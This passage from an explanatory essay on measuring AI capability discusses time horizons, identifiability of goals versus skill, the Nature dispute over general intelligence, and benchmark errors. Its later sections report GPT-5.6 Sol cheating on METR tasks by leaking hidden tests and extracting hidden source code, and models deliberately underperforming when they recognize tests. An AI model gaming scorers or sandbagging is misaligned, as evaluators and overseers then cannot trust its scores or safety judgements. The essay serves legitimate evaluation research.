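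He also finds that the gap is widening. From June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. According to Naam, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress, overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than a hundred. He would like more companies to publish such data. Anthropic has released nothing as detailed, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

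Naam's evidence counts strongly against reading a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do two days of a colleague's work. It is less of a problem for METR, which had already warned against that reading. Part of the gap comes from measuring different people's time. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast as METR's professionals. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, and the full factor of ten applies, the gap at OpenAI shrinks from a factor of 33 to about three. Messier tasks and stricter judgements of success could plausibly explain the rest.

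His comparison also uses extrapolated horizons, and METR had told people not to trust even its measured horizons above 16 hours at the 50% level. The rule of five points per doubling came from older models. If it no longer holds, the extrapolation is wrong, but METR's tests could still be accurate for the tasks they contain.

The slower growth is harder to dismiss, because a constant difference in how people count time would not change the growth rate. But four months is a short period, and the tasks changed during it. OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to hand to agents, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement since March.

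Such changes could raise or lower the figures. Suppose half the tasks staff give agents are monitoring, at which the agents succeed 79% of the time, and half are writing code to run models, at which the agents succeed 25% of the time. The overall success rate is 52%. If staff learn from experience to make four-fifths of their requests monitoring tasks, the rate rises to 68% even though the agents are no better. But as agents improve, staff may trust them with harder problems of the same length, and the success rate will then understate the agents' progress. OpenAI could separate these effects by running its March agents and its October agents on the same sample of real tasks.

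## What behaviour can show about an agent's competence

Researchers who test language models have to infer what a model can do from what it did, much like researchers who study crows or small children.

### Successes and failures

Suppose someone opens a safe with a six-digit code on the first try. A random guess would work one time in a million, so the person almost certainly knew the code or knows how to crack safes. If the person walks away from the locked safe, we learn much less about their ability. Perhaps they couldn't open it, didn't want what was inside, or didn't realize anyone expected them to try.

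Success is stronger evidence than failure on hard tasks that agents can rarely solve by luck or copying. Suppose that agents with some ability pass a test of it 60% of the time, while agents without it pass 1% of the time by luck. A pass multiplies the odds that an agent has the ability by 60, but a failure divides them by only about 2.5. The opposite is true of an easy true-or-false question. If able agents get it right 99% of the time and the others 50%, a right answer only about doubles the odds, while a wrong one divides them by 50.

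Five independent failures on the harder test would divide the odds that the agent is competent by about 93. But repeated failures are weaker evidence if the agent misunderstands the instructions in the same way each time, because they aren't independent.

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky made a distinction much like the one between capability and performance, but called the underlying capacity *competence*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a false-belief test, like the one about Sally's marble, because the wording of the question confuses her.

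Animal researchers have long had to interpret failures that may not reflect a lack of ability. In the mirror test, they put a visible mark on an animal and see whether it uses a mirror to find and remove the mark. An animal that leaves the mark alone may not recognize itself, or it may not care about the mark. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) add in *Just aware enough* that crows, which are highly social, and octopuses, which live mostly alone under water, need different information and have different ways to act on it. A single test could easily favour one of them, so researchers try to make comparisons "species-fair".

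Comparisons between people and language models often don't meet this standard. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a study in which people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences. The people received instructions, training and feedback, but the models received none. When another researcher gave a model a few worked examples, it did as well as people or better. Hu and Frank found a similar effect in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024). A model may assign a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied" and still answer wrongly when asked which is better. Answering the question takes an extra skill, which weaker models are more likely to lack.

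A tester can also err by excusing every failure. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) proposes the sensible condition that a failure leaves the case for an ability intact only if some plausible explanation accounts for the failure better than a lack of the ability does. Language models have trouble counting the letters in "strawberry", for example, but they receive the word as a few multi-letter tokens, so the failure resembles poor eyesight more than poor reasoning. The best check is to remove the suspected obstacle and test again. If the model still fails when it receives the letters one by one, tokenization no longer explains the failure.

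Researchers should allow the same excuses for an error whether a person or a machine makes it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's name for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human competence. A researcher who attributes a person's grammatical error to tiredness but a model's to a lack of grammatical knowledge is making this mistake.

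### Why behaviour doesn't separate goals from skill

A grandfather loses every game of chess to his six-year-old granddaughter. He may be a terrible player who wants to win, or a good one who wants her to win. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that choosing the simplest explanation of the behaviour is not enough to resolve this ambiguity.

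They split an agent into a *reward function* R, which represents its goals by giving each action in each situation a number, and a *planner* p, which turns goals into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, or *policy*, π. An explanation fits if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose R gives the grandfather a point for every move that helps him lose. The reward function −R takes a point away for the same moves, so someone with that goal wants to avoid losing. At least three explanations fit his play:

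| Explanation | What he wants | How he picks his moves |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximizer of R | To lose | Always the best move for his goal |
| Perfect minimizer of −R | To win | Always the worst move for his goal |
| Fixed rule | Nothing | Follows a rule that happens to give these moves |

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner given that goal would produce that behaviour. The proof is trivial, because one can always define a planner that ignores the goal and produces the observed behaviour.

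Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Even if the grandfather beats strong adults, his games don't prove that he has been letting the child win, though most people will conclude that he has. A perfect minimizer who wanted to beat the child and lose to the adults would play exactly the same games.

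Armstrong and Mindermann found that Occam's razor doesn't eliminate the second and third explanations, silly as they seem. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program. Any explanation that fits has to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour. The fixed rule is the behaviour with an empty goal attached, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. Turning a maximizer of R into a minimizer of −R takes only two minus signs, so those two explanations are about equally simple.

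The explanation people would find reasonable is probably more complex than the fixed rule. It has to include the person's goals and the exact strength of every bias, and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step without proving it. The result also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, a weakness it shares with universal intelligence.

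The result weakens measurements of capability less than it first seems to, because all three explanations describe the same behaviour. If the grandfather beats a grandmaster, he can produce winning moves, whatever he wants and however he chooses them. The ambiguity mainly affects what we can conclude from failure, since losing shows weakness only if the player was trying to win. It also affects measures that depend on the agent's preferences, such as optimization power.

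### What it costs to remove the ambiguity

Observers get around the problem by assuming something that behaviour alone can't confirm:

| Assumption | What the observer can then infer | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pursues its goals well, apart from random slips | Its goals | Systematic mistakes look like wishes |
| The agent wants a high score | Its skill | Indifference and deliberate failure look like inability |
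| The observer can interpret the agent's internal workings | Possibly both | The parts may not mean what they seem to mean |
| Ordinary human judgements about what is reasonable are right | Both, roughly | These judgements vary between cultures, and even within one person |

Almost every benchmark relies on the assumption that the agent wants a high score. This assumption is usually reasonable for a student in an exam but doubtful for an octopus, and it was false in the tests where GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed.

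Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show why it helps to examine an agent's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob has been playing confidently, and she decides to stay in. Her decision fits two explanations. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he will beat her. An observer who could see that her estimate used only her cards could tell that she wanted the money, but only if they had correctly identified which part of her brain represented the cards.

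A slightly wrong assumption about how an agent chooses its actions can lead to large errors in the goals inferred from its behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how much ambiguity about goals remains under the standard models of behaviour, and how far real behaviour can depart from those models before the inferred goals are wrong. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers agents that weigh present and future rewards inconsistently, as impulsive people do. In some environments, these agents' behaviour doesn't reveal enough about their goals to determine what they would do if they weighed rewards consistently.

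Even a competent agent with a known goal can be unpredictable in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that knows exactly how often each of two treatments works. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that guarantees good blood pressure. Only two in five of the earlier patients had good blood pressure, so nobody has seen how the other three would respond to either treatment with it. The AI's internal model of the world must fill that gap somehow, and at least two models fit everything that anyone has observed. I calculated these success rates from the equations in the paper:

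| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier patients, under both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the new drug, according to one model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the new drug, according to the other | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model will choose B for the new patients, and an AI with the second will choose A. The doctors could not determine which model their AI has from any amount of data on the earlier patients. Bellot and colleagues derive limits on how well an observer can predict an AI's choices under new conditions. The observer can sometimes rule out certain actions, and is more likely to manage this if the new condition was already common in the old environment. A record of success therefore supports predictions about similar conditions much better than predictions about new ones.

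### How a verdict depends on the observer

A coin toss is random enough for two friends deciding who goes first, unless one of them has sensors and a computer fast enough to calculate how the coin will land. Cryptographers call a sequence *pseudorandom* relative to a class of observers if none of them can distinguish it from a truly random one. *Pseudointelligence* (Murty, Paradise and Sharma, 2023) applies this idea to intelligence.

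Their evaluator is a program with limited resources. It puts questions to a model, can choose each one in light of the earlier answers, and finally accepts or rejects the model as having some capability. Its power to tell a model g from the true capability μ is

$$\text{dist}_e(g, \mu) = \left|\Pr[e \text{ accepts } g] - \Pr[e \text{ accepts } \mu]\right|$$

Suppose a program adds numbers by looking up the answer in a table of every sum of two numbers below 1,000. An examiner who asks only about such numbers can't distinguish this program from one that can really add. If an examiner instead picks pairs of numbers below 10,000 at random, the table will cover only 1% of the questions, and the examiner will expose the program almost immediately. Only the second examiner can therefore reasonably conclude that a program that passes can add.

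Murty and colleagues use "pseudointelligent" to describe a training method, not a single trained model. A method qualifies if, for every capability in some class, it very probably produces a model that the evaluator can't distinguish from something that really has that capability. They conclude that evaluators need more resources as developers put more into models, but leave the question of how much more to future work.

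They also reject claims of intelligence that rest on a model's evaluation of itself. If a model calculates 7 × 8 as 54, an evaluator built from it will accept 54. A model used to judge competitors can also favour its own answers. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate and an early Claude model gave its own a 25% higher one.

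*What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026) defines intelligence in terms of the observer's limits. Agent A is at least as intelligent as agent B if A can imitate B so well that B does at most slightly better than guessing at telling the imitation from another copy of B. A is strictly more intelligent if B can't also imitate A that well. The definition needs no list of tasks, and Mitropolsky argues that it gets better as models learn about it, because they become better at questioning each other.

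This definition has odd consequences. A poet and a chess master may each be unable to imitate the other, in which case it ranks neither above the other. Mitropolsky writes that any two agents are always comparable, but his definition doesn't guarantee it. An agent that can't distinguish anything would also rank no higher than a program that prints random letters, however good the agent was at mathematics. The ranking may also be inconsistent. If A can imitate B and B can imitate C, then A should be able to imitate C, but Mitropolsky proved this only for a modified test and agents that satisfy extra conditions. When he published the idea in March 2026, his experiments on current models were still under way.

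*Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed, draws a more pessimistic conclusion. It argues that reliable evaluation requires the evaluator and the system to have similar enough senses and ways of interpreting what they sense. As the two diverge, evaluation becomes less accurate, and eventually the evaluator can no longer judge the system's general intelligence. This seems right for an observer who has to follow the system's reasoning, but observers often need to recognize only the result.

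### Measuring an agent that is better than you

Yudkowsky points out that a spectator can predict that a chess champion will beat an amateur without being able to predict the champion's moves. Someone who could predict every move would play as well as the champion. Predicting the win takes only the champion's record, the rules and the belief that the champion is trying to win. Huyen similarly notes that it is easier to see who won a chess game than to judge how strong a single move was.

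Matching agents against each other turns such results into a scale. If A scores 76% against B, and B scores 76% against C, the rating formula that chess organizations use predicts that A will score about 91% against C. The person who keeps the ratings doesn't have to understand any of the games. However, the ratings apply only to chess, and the method requires a rule for deciding who won. If people decide by choosing the answer they like better, the ratings again depend on how well those people can judge.

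Observers can also use the fact that many answers are easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) defines checkability strictly. A *prover*, which supplies solutions, is checkable if its correct answers can always convince some verifier that can never be tricked into accepting a wrong one. Few answers outside mathematics and programming come close to meeting this standard.

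In practice, checking an answer can take less computation than producing one and still be beyond a weaker observer. *Variation in Verification* (2025) compared two ways of using GPT-4o on 181 mathematics problems. GPT-4o used 483 tokens per problem when it wrote the solutions and only 193 when it checked those of a much smaller model. The results were equally good, but the stronger model was checking the weaker one. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to the case of a weaker observer. In a task about reading genetic sequences, models almost never produced a valid answer, yet several could tell valid answers from invalid ones. With networks of electrical resistors, they made systematic mistakes even in checking, despite writing out long calculations.

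A weak verifier can sometimes make a stronger party, the prover, do most of the checking. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes protocols in which the prover defends a claim about a model and the verifier runs only a limited number of evaluations itself. In one numerical example, an improved protocol needs about a twentieth as many verifier evaluations as the basic version. The verifier must still be able to carry out those evaluations.

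All these methods fail when nobody can recognize a good result in time. Suppose an AI advises a government on whether to enter a war. The outcome may take decades to become clear, nobody can observe what the other decision would have led to, and people may disagree about whether the outcome was good. There is no opponent to beat, and checking the advice properly could take as much expertise as producing it. An observer can check individual facts and the adviser's record on easier questions, but neither shows that the advice is better than a competent person's.

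### The dispute in *Nature*

In February 2026, four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, call the evidence clear. According to Johnson, who describes their argument for the university, they look for breadth, meaning ability in many fields, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. They set out three levels of evidence:

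- ordinary literacy and conversation, as in a Turing test
- expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields
- revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make

They hold that the best models have reached the first two levels, and that requiring the third would exclude nearly everyone. They also reject requirements that individual people don't meet, such as never making things up. They see no reason to require a body that can move, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech.

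The most convincing argument for inferring intelligence from behaviour is that people already do this with each other. They conclude that a colleague is intelligent after seeing her deal with many different problems, without inspecting her brain. Each new success makes luck or memorization a less likely explanation. A lookup table could fake addition, but it could not hold answers to all the open-ended requests that people make of a language model. Anyone who accepts this kind of evidence for a colleague needs a reason to reject it for a machine.

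Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that statistical approximation is not general intelligence. They say that different processes can produce the same behaviour, and that only some of them will keep working when conditions change. Pigeons, for example, can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, even among new photographs, but this doesn't show that they can reason flexibly about people.

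In a comparison of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources, the final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while models tended to give confident answers. In medical studies, models stayed accurate when key information was missing, yet became unstable after minor changes to the task. A model that gives the right diagnosis without the test results needed to make it is probably relying on something other than signs of the illness.

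Some of their other arguments are weaker. They point to small estimated effects on productivity and to the few companies that report meaningful returns, but both also depend on how quickly companies reorganize their work. They also appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, though that definition covers only success, not the process behind it. A difference in process is not a defect in itself. Millière and Rathkopf conclude that a network can be competent at addition even if it adds by a general method unlike the human one. An unfamiliar process is evidence against general intelligence only if it leads to failures that a general ability would avoid.

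In a separate reply, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we already know language models work by statistically predicting tokens, and that this explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. To establish general intelligence, he says, we would have to find behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. But no machine could pass this test, because a machine's mechanism always explains what it does. A complete account of the neurons in a person's brain would presumably explain that person's behaviour too, and nobody would conclude that the person had no intelligence.

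Two experiments could help decide between Chen's side and Marcus's. In the first, researchers could write new problems in many fields, give them to people and models with the same instructions and practice, and then change the problems slightly. If the models' scores fell much further than people's, that would support Quattrociocchi and colleagues. If both groups' scores fell by about the same amount in field after field, the pigeon comparison would become hard to defend. In the second, researchers could remove the information that an answer depends on. A system that understands the problem should then become less accurate and less confident, while one that relies on a shortcut might show little change.

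After the *Nature* article was published, GPT-6 Astra played the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 efficiently, which counts against the view that models only repeat patterns and can't adapt to anything new. A harder test would put models and people into unfamiliar jobs for several weeks, with incomplete information and changing goals.

Even that might not end the argument, because the two sides also disagree about what general intelligence requires. Chen and colleagues ask whether a model has the kind of general ability that an individual person has, and allow it to be unreliable in ways that people aren't. Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat reliability under new conditions as part of general intelligence. If a model solved more unfamiliar problems than most people but made an absurd mistake every week, both sides could agree on those facts and still disagree about whether it had general intelligence.

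## Why a test score can overstate or understate capability

Disputes like the one in *Nature* start from test scores, which can be too high or too low. Several audits and evaluations in 2026 found large errors in both directions, sometimes in the same benchmark.

### Scores that are too high

#### Contamination

A benchmark is *contaminated* for a model if its questions or answers were in the model's training data. A well-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024. Each problem comes from an issue, such as a bug report, that the developers of an open-source project have already resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests. The projects are public, so their fixes and release notes can easily end up in training data.

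OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for contamination in versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each problem, GPT-5 received the official solution and had 15 turns to draw out what the tested model had memorized. All three models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the wording for some problems. For one problem, Gemini 3 Flash did this from the problem's identification number alone, including the line numbers of the change.

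This shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much that raised their scores. One rough indication is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If it owed all 31 successes to its training data, they raised its score by 6.2 percentage points. In one of these problems, which involved the web framework Django, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1. A programmer who knew Django well might have remembered it too, so there is no sharp line between contamination and useful knowledge.

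#### Tuning to the test

A developer can also raise a score by training on questions similar to the test's, without using the test's own. *How to game the METR plot* explains how this could work with time horizons. Many of METR's tasks come from a collection called HCAST, and anyone can read a short description of each. METR's chart used only 14 tasks in the range of about 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and most HCAST tasks of that length are cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning work. A company could generate practice material for these kinds of task or pay a supplier for it. The post shows only that a company could do this, not that any company's score depends on it.

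Tuning is harder to correct for than contamination because practice also builds real skill. A model that trains on thousands of cybersecurity puzzles gets better at them, but its score becomes misleading when people treat it as evidence about other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* includes this caveat about its own finding that progress sped up. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, which developers had deliberately targeted, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

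#### Exploiting the scorer

A scoring program checks for signs of success, such as passed tests, which a model can sometimes produce without doing the work. METR (2026) found examples of this in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks before the model's release. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

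METR then had to decide how to count these runs. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of some length. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. The table shows its success rate under three rules, next to the horizon that METR calculated for Sol under the same rule:

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | Sol's 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
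| Count it as failure | 3 of 10, or 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 3 of 6, or 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | 7 of 10, or 70% | Over 270 hours | None given |

The horizons differ so much because a model's success rate falls only gradually as tasks get longer. With the slope calculated earlier for Claude Opus 4.5, raising the success rate at a given task length from 30% to 70% would make the horizon about 18 times as long. Sol's highest estimate was at least 24 times its lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a horizon of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

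METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. This can be too short, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly. It can also be too long, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and gives a figure far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

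METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It said the rate of cheating probably depends partly on the prompt and the exact wording of the tasks, so another tester could have found a different rate with the same model. METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research, but it based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

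A cleaner result from a later model might not be more trustworthy. METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If future models showed far fewer such problems, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. Undetected cheating would raise a time-horizon estimate and make the data look more orderly.

### Scores that are too low

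#### Faulty questions

Some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified reject correct work. OpenAI examined 138 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

- In 49, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentions, so a correct solution that used another name failed.
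- In 26, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One problem described a single bug, but its tests covered three.
- The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones that models tended to fail. The 82 problems make up 16.4% of all 500. A model that solved only the other problems would score 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. A score well above 84% would therefore be better evidence of memorized solutions than of better programming.

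In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had presented as more realistic and resistant to contamination. Leading models' scores on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and then OpenAI audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 problems for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI put the share of broken problems at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. A separate audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the problems were unsolvable.

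If the estimate that 30% of the problems are broken is right, a model could score at most 70% on the sound ones alone. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these have tests that check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The agents found this fault in 4.1% of all problems and the engineers in 9.4%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

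OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so its audits deserve some caution. But it had created one of them and recommended the other, so the results were embarrassing for OpenAI as well. A bigger limitation is that its audit of SWE-bench Verified looked only at problems a model often failed, an approach that will mostly find faults that lower scores and miss tests that are too easy to pass.

Tests written by experts can also contain errors. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that mathematicians wrote and checked, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out a month later. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the final figure as 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

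Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on a consultancy's blog, reports that GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4, the hardest group of problems, rose from about 35% to 72.5%. The post attributes most of this rise to corrections to the benchmark, which is only just possible. Tier 4 originally had 50 problems, of which Epoch corrected 12 and removed 7. If GPT-5.5 had kept all of its roughly 18 original right answers and also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored 30 out of 43, or 70%. The corrections probably had a smaller effect than that, and different settings or ordinary variation between runs may explain the rest.

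According to the post, the ranking of the models stayed much the same. Errors that affect all models about equally can lower every score without changing the order. A buyer who wanted the best model for mathematics could still use the old scores, but anyone who read them as the share of research-level problems that AI could solve would have badly underestimated that share.

#### Weak prompts, missing tools and small budgets

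*Elicitation* means getting a system to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, tools, training or a larger budget. An ordinary result and a well-elicited one can differ enormously, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Worked examples in the prompt also made a difference in the grammar study that Millière and Rathkopf describe.

Elicitation adds fewer points when a model already solves most of a test. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that Sol scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, when working on its own, and 91.9 in a mode that divides the work among several copies, or *subagents*. The gain was only 3.1 points, but it removed more than a quarter of the remaining failures.

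Limits on tokens and computing time can hold down scores even on tests with no overall time limit. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI makes a model submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens and ends the session at a million. It also stops any calculation the model runs that takes longer than 30 seconds. Google's AI co-mathematician scored 48% on the original Tier 4 without the limits that applied to other models, compared with about 35% for GPT-5.5. Because these are different systems, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the limits.

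A larger budget can reveal an ability that a cheaper test misses, but in METR's NanoGPT experiment it revealed little additional ability in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

An improved harness can also create more opportunities to cheat. *Sol loves to cheat* (2026) describes a harness built by the programmer jumploops, in which a supervising agent has other agents write a design document before they write any code. This harness solved several Terminal-Bench tasks that OpenAI's standard harness had failed, and its score eventually reached 94%. jumploops then discovered that GPT-5.6 Sol had started to cheat. Some of the apparent gain from better elicitation may therefore have come from exploiting the test.

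One way to check a harness is to reproduce someone else's published result. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, did this before testing models on SWE-bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the group fixed several problems in its testing software and then reproduced OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's own coding agent. This check can catch a harness that is worse than the developer's, but it can't show that the developer's harness gets the best out of the model.

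### Accurate scores for the wrong ability

A test with new questions, sound scoring and a good harness can still mislead if it measures something other than the ability in its title. A test's *construct validity* is the degree to which it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Suppose a benchmark of mathematical reasoning reuses questions from an exam that forbids calculators. Those questions will use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model could get every question right and still make mistakes whenever the numbers are large.

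For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 expert reviewers looked for this kind of problem in 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or safety, without a clear or agreed definition. About 27% relied on convenience sampling, meaning they used whatever questions were easy to obtain. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the others often couldn't tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

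Their eight recommendations are for designers to define the ability being tested, keep other abilities out of the test, choose representative questions, acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse the models' mistakes and explain why the test is a valid measure of the ability. The last is the hardest because it requires evidence from outside the test.

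The review shows that evidence of validity is often missing, but not that the tests are invalid. Zhou and colleagues provide more direct evidence, since their demand ratings showed that some supposed tests of reasoning mostly required knowledge. In another example, from METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI agent attempted a small set of real software tasks, and its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. The test results were accurate, but they were poor evidence that the agent could write code that a project would accept.

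### What a low score can show

Models can also underperform on purpose. Recent models often recognize when they are being tested. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a published report on the model's capabilities and risks, as describing more signs of this than in GPT-6 Astra.

These possibilities matter most when evaluators use a low score to conclude that a system is safe. Failing a test can't prove that a system lacks a skill, and how strongly it suggests this depends on how often a system with the skill would fail. Suppose that systems without a dangerous skill fail a test of it 99% of the time. If systems with the skill would fail only 5% of the time, a failure divides the odds that a system has the skill by about 20. If faulty questions, poor elicitation and deliberate failure together raise that 5% to 33%, a failure divides the odds by only 3.

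Using several different tests helps more than repeating one, though their results can conflict. On OpenAI's biological tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor at one level of difficulty and slightly better at a higher one. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found both gains and losses. Mowshowitz thinks the best explanation is that the model recognized some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. He points to suspicious signs in two outside evaluations and may be right, but different questions and harnesses could also produce this pattern. The disagreement is reason enough not to treat the lowest result as the model's limit.

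Evaluators can also look for evidence that a model was trying. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about what could make the results misleading. Both checks depend on the developer giving access to the reasoning and answering truthfully.

Careful evaluators limit their conclusions accordingly. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk improvement for only two dangers, the automation of AI research and models that copy themselves and operate outside human control. That judgement rested partly on METR's belief that OpenAI had made no risky changes to the model's design, training incentives or access to tools.

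OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The table lists the main causes of error with the best available indication of their size. The sizes come from particular models and tests, so readers can't use them to correct other scores.

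| Cause | Effect on the score | Measured size | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Too high | Perhaps 6 points for GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified | Ask the model to recite answers; use new, private questions |
| Tuning to the test | Too high | No clean measurement | Try different tests of the same skill |
| Exploiting the scorer | Too high | 11.3 hours or over 270 for GPT-5.6 Sol | Read the runs; report results under each counting rule |
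| Tests that accept incomplete work | Too high | 4.1–9.4% of SWE-bench Pro problems | Have experts review work that passed |
| Questions that reject correct work | Too low | At least 16% of SWE-bench Verified problems | Audit the questions that strong models fail |
| Weak prompt | Too low | Enough to reverse a comparison with people on grammar | Give models the same instructions and examples as people |
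| Poor harness | Too low | 13.3% instead of 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on public ARC-AGI-3 games | Reproduce published scores; try the developer's harness |
| Missing tools or small budget | Too low | 3.1 points for Sol without subagents on Terminal-Bench | Add tools and budget until the score stops rising |
| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | Unknown | Review the model's reasoning; compare independent tests |
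| Poor construct validity | Either | Varies with the ability people infer from the score | Compare scores with results on real work |

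## How people judge competence without a formal test

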